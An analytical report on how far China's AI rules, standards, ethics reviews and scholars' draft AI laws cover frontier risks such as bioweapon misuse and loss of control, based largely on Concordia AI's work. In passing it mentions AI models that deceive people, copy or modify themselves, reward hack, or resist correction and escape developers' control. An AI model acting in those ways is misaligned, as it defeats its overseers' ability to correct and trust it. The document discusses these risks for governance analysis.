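# How far China's AI rules cover frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's reports

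## What Concordia AI's reports examine and how they judge the rules

China has introduced binding AI rules in stages, covering content recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and other synthetic media, and, since 2023, generative AI services such as chatbots. Those rules grew mainly out of concerns about social stability and data security. Advanced AI could also pose more serious dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting in ways that nobody can correct or stop. Since October 2023, Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, has published a series of English-language reports that examine whether China's rules cover such dangers.

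Concordia AI (安远AI in Chinese) advises on AI safety in China, helps build technical safety research there and promotes international cooperation. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a short profile of its founder and chief executive. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes the organisation as independent, with no affiliation to or funding from any government or political group. It also discloses that Concordia AI has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says this work was unrelated to the report. It does not name the companies, so readers cannot tell whether any of the developers Concordia AI assesses is also a client.

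The first report, about 160 pages long, came out shortly before the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Tse shared it with other attendees. An update of 107 slides followed on 14 May 2024, and then a review of 2024. The 2026 edition appeared on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website. Concordia AI also tracks developments in a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which published its thirty-first brief on 29 October 2026. Much of this output covers technical papers, diplomacy, company practice, expert opinion and polls rather than rules. Domestic governance takes up one chapter of the 2024 update.

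### What counts as a frontier risk

Concordia AI took its focus on "frontier AI" from the Bletchley summit. Its 2024 update sorts systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do, and defines frontier AI as those at the harmful end. This includes general-purpose models from about the level of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 upwards, and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes the weaker GPT-3, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The definition sets no threshold for computing power or test scores. By 2026 standards, a boundary at GPT-3.5 would include practically every chatbot on the market, so only the kind of harm the definition describes still helps separate frontier AI from other systems.

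The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security. English-speaking specialists use "AI safety" for preventing harm that AI systems cause through accident or misuse, and "AI security" for protecting the systems themselves against attack. A Chinese official who promises to strengthen 人工智能安全 may be thinking of runaway AI or of leaked data. Where the context does not make the meaning clear, Concordia AI translates the term as "safety/security".

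It then excludes lethal autonomous weapons, because the reports deal with non-military risks. It also excludes most of information security, including protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers, securing its data, and guarding the buildings where developers work. It keeps two borderline topics: the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and how well a model holds up when someone deliberately tries to trick it.

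Much of what Chinese regulators call AI safety is content security, which means keeping illegal or politically unacceptable material out of training data and models' answers. Concordia AI states this plainly without judging it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is much harsher. It welcomes dialogue on catastrophic risks, but argues that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. The two accounts are compatible. Concordia AI's way of sorting the rules is useful for assessing catastrophic risk because it prevents censorship rules from being counted as protection against bioweapons, but its reports don't cover what else those rules do.

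### Five layers of governance

Concordia AI divides domestic governance into five layers: guidance from national leaders, national regulations and policies, a system of ethics reviews for science and technology, voluntary standards, and local government policy. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk from later in 2024 based on the report she co-wrote, Kwan Yee Ng presented these layers as ranging from harder to softer measures. Guidance does not quite fit that scale, because a resolution of the party leadership does not regulate any company directly but sets the direction for the ministries that do.

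In spring 2024 Concordia AI found little about frontier safety in public material from China's top leadership. The government's annual work report launched an initiative on AI applications but did not mention large models, and the public material from Premier Li Qiang's visits to AI laboratories mentioned safety only briefly, on one presentation slide. That July, a plenary meeting of the party leadership proposed oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The official study guide to the resolution, which President Xi Jinping co-edited, lists AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside biological security and natural disasters. Ng called this one of the strongest public signs that China's top leaders were concerned.

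The second layer holds the binding rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services offered to the public, leads on most of them. It regulates providers largely through registration and a mandatory security assessment. A general AI law would also belong in this layer, but in 2024 there were only a plan for one and drafts by legal scholars. The layer also includes softer national policies. For example, the 2024 update mentions a call for research proposals from the National Natural Science Foundation, worth about $400,000, in which two of six research directions concerned the safety of large models and their alignment with human values.

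Concordia AI could say least about the third layer, ethics reviews. China set up these reviews for certain kinds of AI research in 2023, but by May 2024 there was little public information about how companies and institutes carried them out.

The fourth layer is standards, and the key body is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Its documents are formally voluntary, but, as Ng explained, the assessments that the binding rules require have largely followed a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. A voluntary document can therefore determine in practice what a company must do to meet a legal duty.

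Ng counted six provincial governments with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The policies mostly promote the industry, with some clauses on safety testing and ethics. Concordia AI watches provincial policies because China often tests policies in the provinces before adopting them nationally.

### How the verdict has changed

The October 2023 report's main finding on the rules was that China had "powerful domestic governance tools", which it was not using against frontier AI risks but could use that way in future. Anyone can check the claim about current use against the texts of the rules. The claim about future use is a forecast, which depends on whether the tools suit the job and whether regulators want to use them for it.

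By May 2024, Concordia AI was calling the regulatory system relatively mature. Its update that month noted that no new binding regulation on frontier AI had appeared in six months and that frontier concerns were entering other national policies. It repeated its earlier forecast in a milder form, saying that the existing rules let regulators experiment with tools that could one day govern frontier AI. The update also gives mixed evidence of the government's willingness to regulate. The government relaxed its first draft of the generative AI rules in 2023 after companies objected, which Concordia AI took as a signal of support for building more capable models. However, the final rules still imposed costs that companies in most other countries did not face.

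Later that year, Ng said explicitly that regulators could use the tools to address frontier risks if they became concerned about them. Much of what Concordia AI has published since can be read as evidence about whether regulators have become concerned.

At the end of 2025, official Chinese concern about frontier risks appeared limited. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covered a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. The government's white paper on arms control, covered in the same brief, mentioned the combination of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. It did not mention other ways AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction, nor did it mention cyberattacks.

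Concordia AI's 2026 reports have a different tone. *AI Safety in China #26* records that TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety and that a major state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks to its benchmark. TC260 also published a report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report deals mostly with everyday failures such as data leaks, but also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to step in. In September, the newsletter reported in a headline that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

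Official bodies now name the risks that in 2023 appeared mostly in scientists' speeches and open letters. This weakens the suspicion that regulators had not noticed these risks, but it does not by itself overturn the first claim from 2023. Working groups, benchmarks and warnings do not require developers to test anything, so determining whether China now uses its tools against frontier risks requires examining each instrument separately.

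### What public documents can and cannot show

Concordia AI studies governance by collecting public documents and reading them closely. It keeps a running database of Chinese laws, standards and policy papers. For technical research, it has explicit counting rules. In 2024, it listed a research group as a key group only if one of the group's senior authors had at least three frontier safety papers in the past year. The governance chapter has no such rules. A conclusion that a standard is "focused on content security" is a judgement about the text, and it is usually easy to check because the text is public.

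Companies' internal practices are much harder to examine than the written rules, and in 2024 Concordia AI called their ethics and governance practices largely a "black box". For example, an executive at Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, had claimed that nearly a fifth of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics. Concordia AI could not verify the figure and found only partial support for it in the company's leading role in an international standard on testing models.

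More recent numbers suggest that Chinese developers still publish few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were out by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The companies may have tested models without publishing the results. The count also gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models, so it probably makes the leading models look worse than they are.

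Regulators may also act in ways that leave no public record. If an official at the CAC asked a developer during registration to check whether its model gives useful help with pathogens, no public document would have to record the request. Concordia AI's reports could miss such a practice and understate what the rules achieve. They could also overstate it, since a paragraph on loss of control in a published framework may change nothing inside a company. The reports are therefore strong evidence of what China's rules say, but only weak evidence of what companies and regulators do because of them.

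### Concordia AI as a participant

Concordia AI also takes part in the field it describes. GovAI notes that Tse advises the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, and sits on the safety committee of the country's AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. In its 2024 update, Concordia AI judged this committee to be the alliance's most active body on frontier safety, though it added that the committee's safety benchmark dealt more with content and data security. It did not mention its own connection to the committee until some thirty slides later, where it listed its appointment as deputy chief expert.

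Concordia AI also has a foreign audience to consider. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 to brief staff on China's approach to AI safety, and that Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted. American researchers mainly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. Concordia AI works for cooperation between the two countries, so it has some reason to find common ground. However, its best-known finding about the rules, "not used against frontier risks", conflicts with that interest because it is unflattering to Chinese regulation in front of a foreign audience.

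Concordia AI is most closely involved with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. Together they wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for developers on handling severe risks from general-purpose models. Before that, in 2024, Concordia AI had criticized the lab for claiming to have reduced "reward hacking" in one of its models (when a model scores well in training without doing what its makers intended) without indicating how it had measured this, and for running no safety benchmarks. The lab has since done more serious safety work. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes evaluations, run partly with the British government's testing software, that brought the lab closer to British and American practice. The partnership may improve safety, but it may also make Concordia AI a less detached judge of guidance that resembles its own.

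Concordia AI also tests models itself, on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched a second version of the platform, and in August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from the change of version. These results help explain why Concordia AI cares what the rules cover, since an assessment that checks only for forbidden content would detect neither the stagnation nor the rise.

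## Binding rules: registration and security assessment

China's binding AI rules consist mainly of three regulations, which took effect in March 2022, January 2023 and August 2023. The first created a filing system for algorithms, and the other two extended it to new kinds of services. All three regulate services offered to users, so a company's obligations depend less on how capable its model is than on who can use it.

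### Three regulations and one registry

The first regulation covers the algorithms that decide what people see online. Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated into English by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), lists personalised feeds, rankings, search filters and dispatch systems. It also lists algorithms that generate or synthesise content, even though the rules took effect almost nine months before ChatGPT was released. Every provider of such a service in mainland China must check its algorithms regularly and must not design them to encourage addiction or overspending.

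A smaller group of providers, those whose services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", must also register. These terms roughly mean that a service could sway what many people think or get them to act together. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must report its algorithm's type and use and attach a self-assessment. If the paperwork is complete, regulators have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. These providers must also carry out a security assessment, and the authorities can run their own and order corrections. Failing to file carries a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but only if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

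As written, the 2022 rules make registration a notification. The provider files when the service is already running, and the regulator checks that the file is complete.

The second regulation deals with "deep synthesis", the official term for using techniques such as deep learning to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) bind companies that offer such services, firms that supply the technology and, in some respects, users. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing. Providers must verify users' identities, screen user inputs and the service's outputs, and label content that could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face.

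The trigger for registration is the same as in 2022, but Article 15 adds another for security assessments. Suppliers must assess a tool, or hire a professional body to do so, if it can edit faces or voices or generate "special items" or scenes that might involve national security. The drafters probably had fake footage in mind, but this is the closest any of the three regulations comes to a duty that depends on what a tool can do.

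The third regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has been in force since 15 August 2023. It applies to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Their general duties include respecting other people's rights, not endangering their physical or mental health, and making output more accurate and reliable. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an entry in the algorithm registry for any service that could influence public opinion, the same condition as in the 2022 rules. A chatbot that discusses any subject with anyone almost certainly meets that condition.

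The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore do not cover a model still in training, a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, or a tool that a firm gives only to its staff. They also do not cover a service sold only to customers abroad. These exemptions apply however capable the model is, so a developer could build a model far stronger than any registered chatbot and have no obligations to the CAC under these measures until it offered the model to the Chinese public.

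Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case because the developer may not run a service. In a May 2025 essay, the legal scholars Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin proposed excusing some developers of open models from algorithm registration if they meet strict conditions, such as publishing risk assessments and making no money from the model. These developers are probably not clearly exempt already, since the proposal would then have little point.

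### How a chatbot gets registered

A Chinese company that wants to open a new chatbot to the public starts by assessing the model itself. The 2023 measures do not explain how. The details come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from the standards committee TC260 dated February 2024.

The company must look for 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and problems specific to certain kinds of service. It checks at least 4,000 items from its training data, and 96% of them must comply. It also tests the chatbot with a bank of questions about the same risks. Concordia AI reported that TC260's October 2023 draft called for staff to check the answers to 1,000 questions by hand, with a pass rate of at least 90%.

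The company then submits its results, along with the lists of forbidden keywords and the test data it used. It must also give the regulators access to the chatbot before release so they can verify its performance. The chatbot is registered only after both the provincial cyberspace authority and the CAC at national level approve the application. Concordia AI, which drew on a Chinese consultancy's explanation of the process, says it resembles a licensing regime. It gives regulators much more leverage than the notification in the 2022 text, because a company that fails can't launch its chatbot.

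Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Zhipu AI's ChatGLM and ByteDance's Skylark were among the first models registered, all on 31 August 2023, just over two weeks after the measures took effect. By March 2024, Concordia AI counted at least 117 registered generative AI products and more than 900 deep synthesis algorithms. By the end of 2024, the number of registered generative AI services had reached 302, of which 238 had registered that year. These figures show that the process handles large numbers of applications, but not how many applications regulators refused or what changes they demanded.

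### Frontier risks named, then dropped

The technical document of February 2024 told providers to pay close attention to frontier risks, which it called "long-term" risks: models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and models that help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, although it did require companies to count how many of 4,000 training samples broke the content rules.

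TC260 then turned the document into a national standard and dropped the passage on long-term risks. The first draft, from May 2024, already omitted it, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) confirms that the final version does too. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version on 25 April 2025, and it took effect that November.

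The final standard kept the 31 risks and the numerical tests. It added a requirement to test in several languages if the service supports them, and it requires models that run on a user's own device to meet equivalent moderation standards. Concordia AI noted that the on-device requirement might affect some open models, but that nobody had explained how to enforce it. Two companion standards came out on the same day. One covers training data and now includes checks on synthetic data. The other covers data annotation, which means labelling examples that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. It requires at least 200 examples for each risk, but cuts the share of annotation that must be for security from 30% to 3%.

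Like the document before them, all three standards are formally voluntary, but a company must submit the matching paperwork to register.

The deleted text was short, but its removal matters because this standard determines what companies test before they launch. The standard now contains less about frontier risk than the document it replaced. TC260 may have moved the subject elsewhere on purpose, since it published a separate voluntary framework in September 2024 that discusses these risks at length. In January 2025 it also listed possible future standards on loss of control and cyber misuse. But a company can register its chatbot without following either.

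### Could the same tools test for bioweapons?

Concordia AI argues that China could use its existing tools to address frontier risks, and it bases this mostly on this registration process. In a 2024 talk, for example, Kwan Yee Ng said that if regulators became worried that AI could help someone develop a biological weapon, they could plausibly ask developers to add a test for this to the self-assessment they already submit. Concordia AI had argued more generally in 2023 that regulators, by setting concrete test methods and pass marks for content, showed they were thinking through how to evaluate a model's security.

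It looks legally possible to add a 32nd risk to the security assessment without new legislation. Article 17 requires an assessment without limiting what it covers, and TC260 can revise the standard that lists the current 31 risks. Regulators already get access to the model before release and can refuse registration. Officials also seem to prefer small changes of this kind. In July 2024 an official of the national legislature signalled a preference for applying existing rules flexibly or passing minor legislation.

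It is harder to tell whether a test added this way would measure the right thing. Regulators designed the process to control content, and it appears to do that effectively. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes tests in which leading Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang or Taiwan, evaded them or repeated official positions. Registration is unlikely to be the only cause, but the results suggest that Chinese developers can and do change a model's behaviour when the state wants them to. That supports Concordia AI's case, at least for misuse that a refusal would prevent.

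The pass marks, however, suit content risks much better than weapons risks. A 90% pass rate makes sense when the aim is to keep unwanted answers rare, but a single complete and correct set of instructions for a pathogen may be enough to cause the harm. The test would also have to include people who try hard to get those instructions. Sampling training data has a similar weakness. If one document in 10,000 contained dangerous laboratory methods, a random sample of 4,000 would miss all of them about two times in three. Adding bioweapons to a list of risks does not create a useful test for them, which would need specialist questions, expert graders and a measure of what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

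The trigger for registration also might not cover dangerous biological tools, which Concordia AI counts as frontier AI. A specialised model for designing proteins or viruses, sold to laboratories, has little influence on public opinion and may never reach the public, so its developer might not have to register it. Regulators could not fix this by changing the self-assessment, because the developer would not have to submit one.

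Timing also limits these tools. A company registers when it wants to launch a service, and by then the model's developer may have used it internally for months. A check before launch makes sense for misuse by the public, but it comes too late if a model escapes its developers' control during training or someone steals it before release. The 2022 rules require providers to keep examining their algorithms after launch, so a new test could be repeated, but none of the three regulations would require it during development.

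A final question is who would run the tests. The CAC is an internet regulator, and judging whether an answer about a virus is dangerous takes different skills from judging whether an answer about politics is acceptable. Chinese institutions have some of the skills needed to test for frontier risks. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had recorded more than 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed research institutions had published tests or benchmarks for frontier risks. A year later, Concordia AI covered a state-affiliated think tank's evaluation of how well coding models resist misuse for cyberattacks. The deep synthesis rules already let companies hire a professional body for an assessment, which offers a model for bringing in outside testers.

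Lack of expertise therefore looks like the weakest of these objections. It is less certain that the state would direct that expertise at frontier risks. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, and named data leaks and hallucinations as the concerns.

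Concordia AI's argument holds up for one important case, a public chatbot that might help someone build a weapon. It is much weaker for specialised scientific models and for loss of control inside a laboratory, where changing the self-assessment would not help. Even for public chatbots, the standard that could most easily have included a bioweapons test came out six months after Ng's talk and did not include one.

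### Ethics review before a project begins

One set of binding rules applies before a model exists. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments issued these rules on research ethics reviews in October 2023, and they have been in force since that December. Institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields must set up a review committee of at least seven members. Researchers must document a project's purpose, its ethical risks and how they plan to reduce them. For certain kinds of AI, the authorities must also arrange an independent expert review before development starts.

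The list for expert review has three AI entries, none of which mentions weapons. One covers systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's emotions or health, and another covers algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The third, the one relevant to frontier risks, covers highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. Concordia AI thought this entry could include a broad range of systems, and remarked that reviews during research and development were unusual among Chinese regulations. An AI agent that controls laboratory equipment might well fall under it. It is much less clear whether training a general-purpose model would, since the developer may not yet know what the model will be able to do.

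On 2 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued separate measures for AI ethics reviews. Concordia AI reports that universities, research institutes and companies must now set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed. An earlier draft had required this only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that condition. An institution can pay an outside service centre to do the review. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and the same centre cannot carry out both.

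Ethics review gives China a legal means of stopping a dangerous project at the planning stage, which registration can't do. But the institution's own committee or a centre it has hired usually makes the first judgement, and a company has obvious reasons to approve its own flagship model. The review also depends on documents that researchers write before they have anything to test. Its value against frontier risks will depend largely on the supporting standards for ethics risk assessment that two state institutes have announced. Committees can currently follow the procedure without checking for dangerous biological knowledge or for signs that a system resists correction. If the standards required those checks, the reviews could become the strongest frontier safeguard in Chinese law.

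### New binding rules since 2024

Regulators continue to issue binding rules, but mostly on problems other than frontier risks. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden markers in its files. This requirement extends the labelling duty in the deep synthesis rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names the labelling requirements as one of the main reasons enforcement tightened in 2026. Labels help people recognise fake videos, but don't prevent a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen.

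The regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, applies to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction". It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as when a user talks about suicide. The final version instead requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. These protections address a serious harm, but one outside Concordia AI's definition of frontier risk. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law also added a clause on AI, but Concordia AI found in *AI Safety in China #23* that the clause created no new legal requirement.

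The export controls of autumn 2026 come closest to regulating models by capability. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), officials led by the Ministry of Commerce had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models since June. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. When the controls arrived, Concordia AI wrote in the headline of its October brief that they did not mean the end of open-weight models.

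To sort models into such tiers, the state would have to measure their capabilities, which would be new in China's binding rules. But export controls restrict where a model may go, so they wouldn't protect people in China from a dangerous model kept there. The controls would create a frontier-risk duty only if developers had to test for dangerous capabilities to get export permission. Neither the options discussed in the summer nor Concordia AI's headline mentions such a test.

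None of these rules is known to require developers to test for weapons misuse or loss of control. Safety standards that Chinese officials announced in November 2026 could change that, but the officials gave no date for them. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, describes the standards as covering AI systems from development onwards.

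## Proposals for a national AI law

A national AI law could cover developers that existing regulations do not, such as a company that trains a very capable model but does not offer it to anyone. The Chinese government has been planning a law since 2023 but had not published a draft by late 2026. Information about its possible contents comes from several complete drafts by legal scholars, which have no official status.

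### More than three years without an official draft

The government first announced the law in June 2023. The State Council, China's cabinet, normally prepares a bill of this kind and submits it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, for review. Concordia AI noted in 2024 that two Standing Committee planning documents issued after the announcement did not directly mention an AI law. However, the State Council's May 2024 plan listed the law as being prepared for submission.

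In July 2024, the legislative official who favoured applying existing rules flexibly also said that AI legislation would proceed step by step. That month, the Third Plenum of the party's Central Committee, a meeting that sets domestic policy about once every five years, called for oversight systems for AI safety. The official English translation of its decision used "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had used "security". The study guide to the decision said that development must not come at the expense of safety.

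Concordia AI was sure the government would carry out this decision, but not that it would do so through a law. Under the plenum's wording, new standards or a new agency could also count as an oversight system. In January 2025 a party conference on law enforcement and legislation called for laws to fill gaps in several fields, including AI. The legislature then kept AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, but no official draft appeared.

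The official wording became more urgent in 2026. *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars in the state newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), quotes the plans that the State Council and the Standing Committee published that May. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee told the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting, but said it would schedule a review only as circumstances allowed.

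On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. AiSeek, which draws on Bloomberg and other outlets, repeats a description of the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI escaping human control. The remarks Caixin reports are much more general and mention neither loss of control nor a date for a draft.

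Meanwhile, in October 2025, the legislature added one clause on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. According to Legal 500's summary, it commits the state to supporting AI innovation, tightening ethics rules, guarding against risks and supervising security more closely. Concordia AI found no new legal requirement in the clause, which gives tasks to the state but none to companies. Its main effect is to give regulators a statutory basis for later AI rules.

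### What the scholars propose

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led the first expert draft. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation that Concordia AI organised and two of its staff edited. A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own text in March 2024. The American research centre CSET translated it as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

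Officials have paid some attention to these drafts. Staff from the legislature's legal affairs commission, the CAC and two ministries attended a meeting where the Zhang draft was discussed. The team that drafted the academy's second version included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). The drafts therefore show which options are being discussed, but they are weak evidence of what the government will choose.

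In 2024 Concordia AI picked out several draft provisions that matter for frontier safety, including those on licences, oversight of large models and value alignment (making a system's goals match human values). The two early drafts differ on nearly all of them.

| Provision | Academy model law 1.0 (August 2023) | Zhang and colleagues (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for risky AI | Permit required before developing or providing anything on a "negative list" (Articles 23–30) | Only where other laws require a licence (Article 49) |
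| Large foundation models | Risk management, outside supervision and a yearly report (Article 43) | Registration, yearly risk assessment and an emergency plan, above an undefined size (Articles 50–57) |
| Alignment of AGI | No specific duty, but a general principle of human control (Article 4) | Value alignment and regular safety assessments (Article 77) |
| New agency | National AI Office (Article 12) | None; existing departments share the work (Articles 58–59) |
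| Highest company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of yearly revenue (Article 61) | 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly turnover (Article 82) |
| Open-source AI | No exemption | Outside the law if free (Article 95); no shared liability for open foundation models (Article 90) |
| Whistleblowers | Anyone may report violations (Article 31), without protection from retaliation | Authorities must handle reports (Article 60), without protection for those who make them |

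The academy's permit system is the strongest safeguard in either text. A developer of AI on the list would have to apply for a permit before starting research and development, submit a safety assessment, and show that it has staff for human supervision and an emergency plan. The authority would normally decide within 45 days of accepting the application. Developers of other AI would only have to make a filing, much as they do for today's algorithm registry.

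How much this would reduce frontier risks depends on the list, which the new agency would write. Under Article 23, the agency would have to consider how important a system is and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. A model that could help design a pathogen fits these criteria well, but one that resists correction without any outside attacker doesn't clearly fit. The agency could therefore leave loss of control off the list and still follow the article. Article 50 of the draft does address loss of control, by requiring providers of listed services to ensure that people can take over at any time.

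Article 43 applies to every developer of a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many uses), whether or not the model is on the list. Its most unusual requirement is that an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, supervise how the developer builds the model. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Concordia AI's Jason Zhou interpreted Article 43 as a response to frontier capabilities and noted that the draft does not define "foundation model".

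Of the two proposals, only the Zhang draft has an explicit alignment duty. Article 77 requires developers of "general AI" to use value alignment and other techniques to make it safe, to assess it regularly and to report the results. Article 94 defines general AI as having "broad cognitive capabilities" that apply in multiple fields, so many of today's chatbots would arguably qualify. Concordia AI calls Article 77 a provision on AGI, though many readers will associate that term with a future system that matches people at most tasks. Article 77 sets no test that a model must pass and does not let the authorities block a release because of a poor result.

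### Later drafts

The academy published version 2.0 in April 2024 and version 3.0 in June 2025. Both keep the negative list. According to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), the additions in version 2.0 mostly concern open-source AI and intellectual property. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, added incentives for open source, a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection could matter a great deal for frontier risks, because employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored a dangerous test result.

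On 9 April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University instead proposed a 13-page "basic law" that leaves most details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector to accompany it. According to Concordia AI, Article 25 prohibits uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, while Article 26 defines high-risk activities. These include activities that affect life or safety, and systems that could cause systemic risk through capabilities such as "social mobilization" or "deep synthesis". These capabilities come largely from China's existing content rules. The list does not include biological or cyber capabilities, although a regulator could probably classify a pathogen-design model as high-risk under the wording on "life" and "safety".

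A Zhejiang University draft followed in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces it through everyday disputes over copyright, false answers and face-swapped videos. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Simplifying those procedures would not necessarily reduce safety, but the effect would depend on which steps a law removed, because the check before launch is also where regulators could most easily add a bioweapons test.

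### A powerful open-weight model under the drafts

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous virus. The company publishes the weights for anyone to download free and runs no chatbot of its own.

Under the Zhang draft, the company might have no duties at all. Article 95 exempts "free and open-source AI" from the law, with no exception for dangerous capabilities. That would remove the alignment duty, the yearly assessment and the fines. The draft does not define "open source", so the company could dispute whether downloadable weights qualify when the training data stays secret. Article 90 also excuses providers of open foundation models from shared liability when others misuse them. That clause would be largely unnecessary if the whole law did not apply to open models, so the drafters may have meant the Article 95 exemption to be narrower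 than its wording.

Even if a court decided that the law applied, the model might not count as "critical AI". Article 50 covers foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scale of use, but gives no figure for any of them. The text joins the three measures with "and", so a model may have to meet all of them, and this one has no users on the day it is released. An efficient model could also have few parameters and still contain a lot of information about viruses.

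Under the draft, a provider would register within seven working days of receiving official notice that its AI is critical, and by then people could have copied the weights many times. The emergency measures in Article 56 include interrupting operation, which a company can do on its own servers but not with other people's copies. Article 42 requires every developer and provider to assess safety risks before offering a product, which is probably the draft's best protection if the exemption does not apply. The article's list of topics includes bias, the public interest and safety risks in general, but doesn't mention weapons.

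The academy's first version has no open-source exemption, so it would treat the same company more strictly. If the agency had put such models on the negative list, the company would have needed a permit before starting development, and refusing one could have prevented the release. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so the agency would need to list models by something known in advance, such as planned computing power. If the model was not on the list, the company would have to file within ten working days after release, too late to recall weights that others had already downloaded. It would still have to follow Article 43 and, under Article 33, test the model's safety before release.

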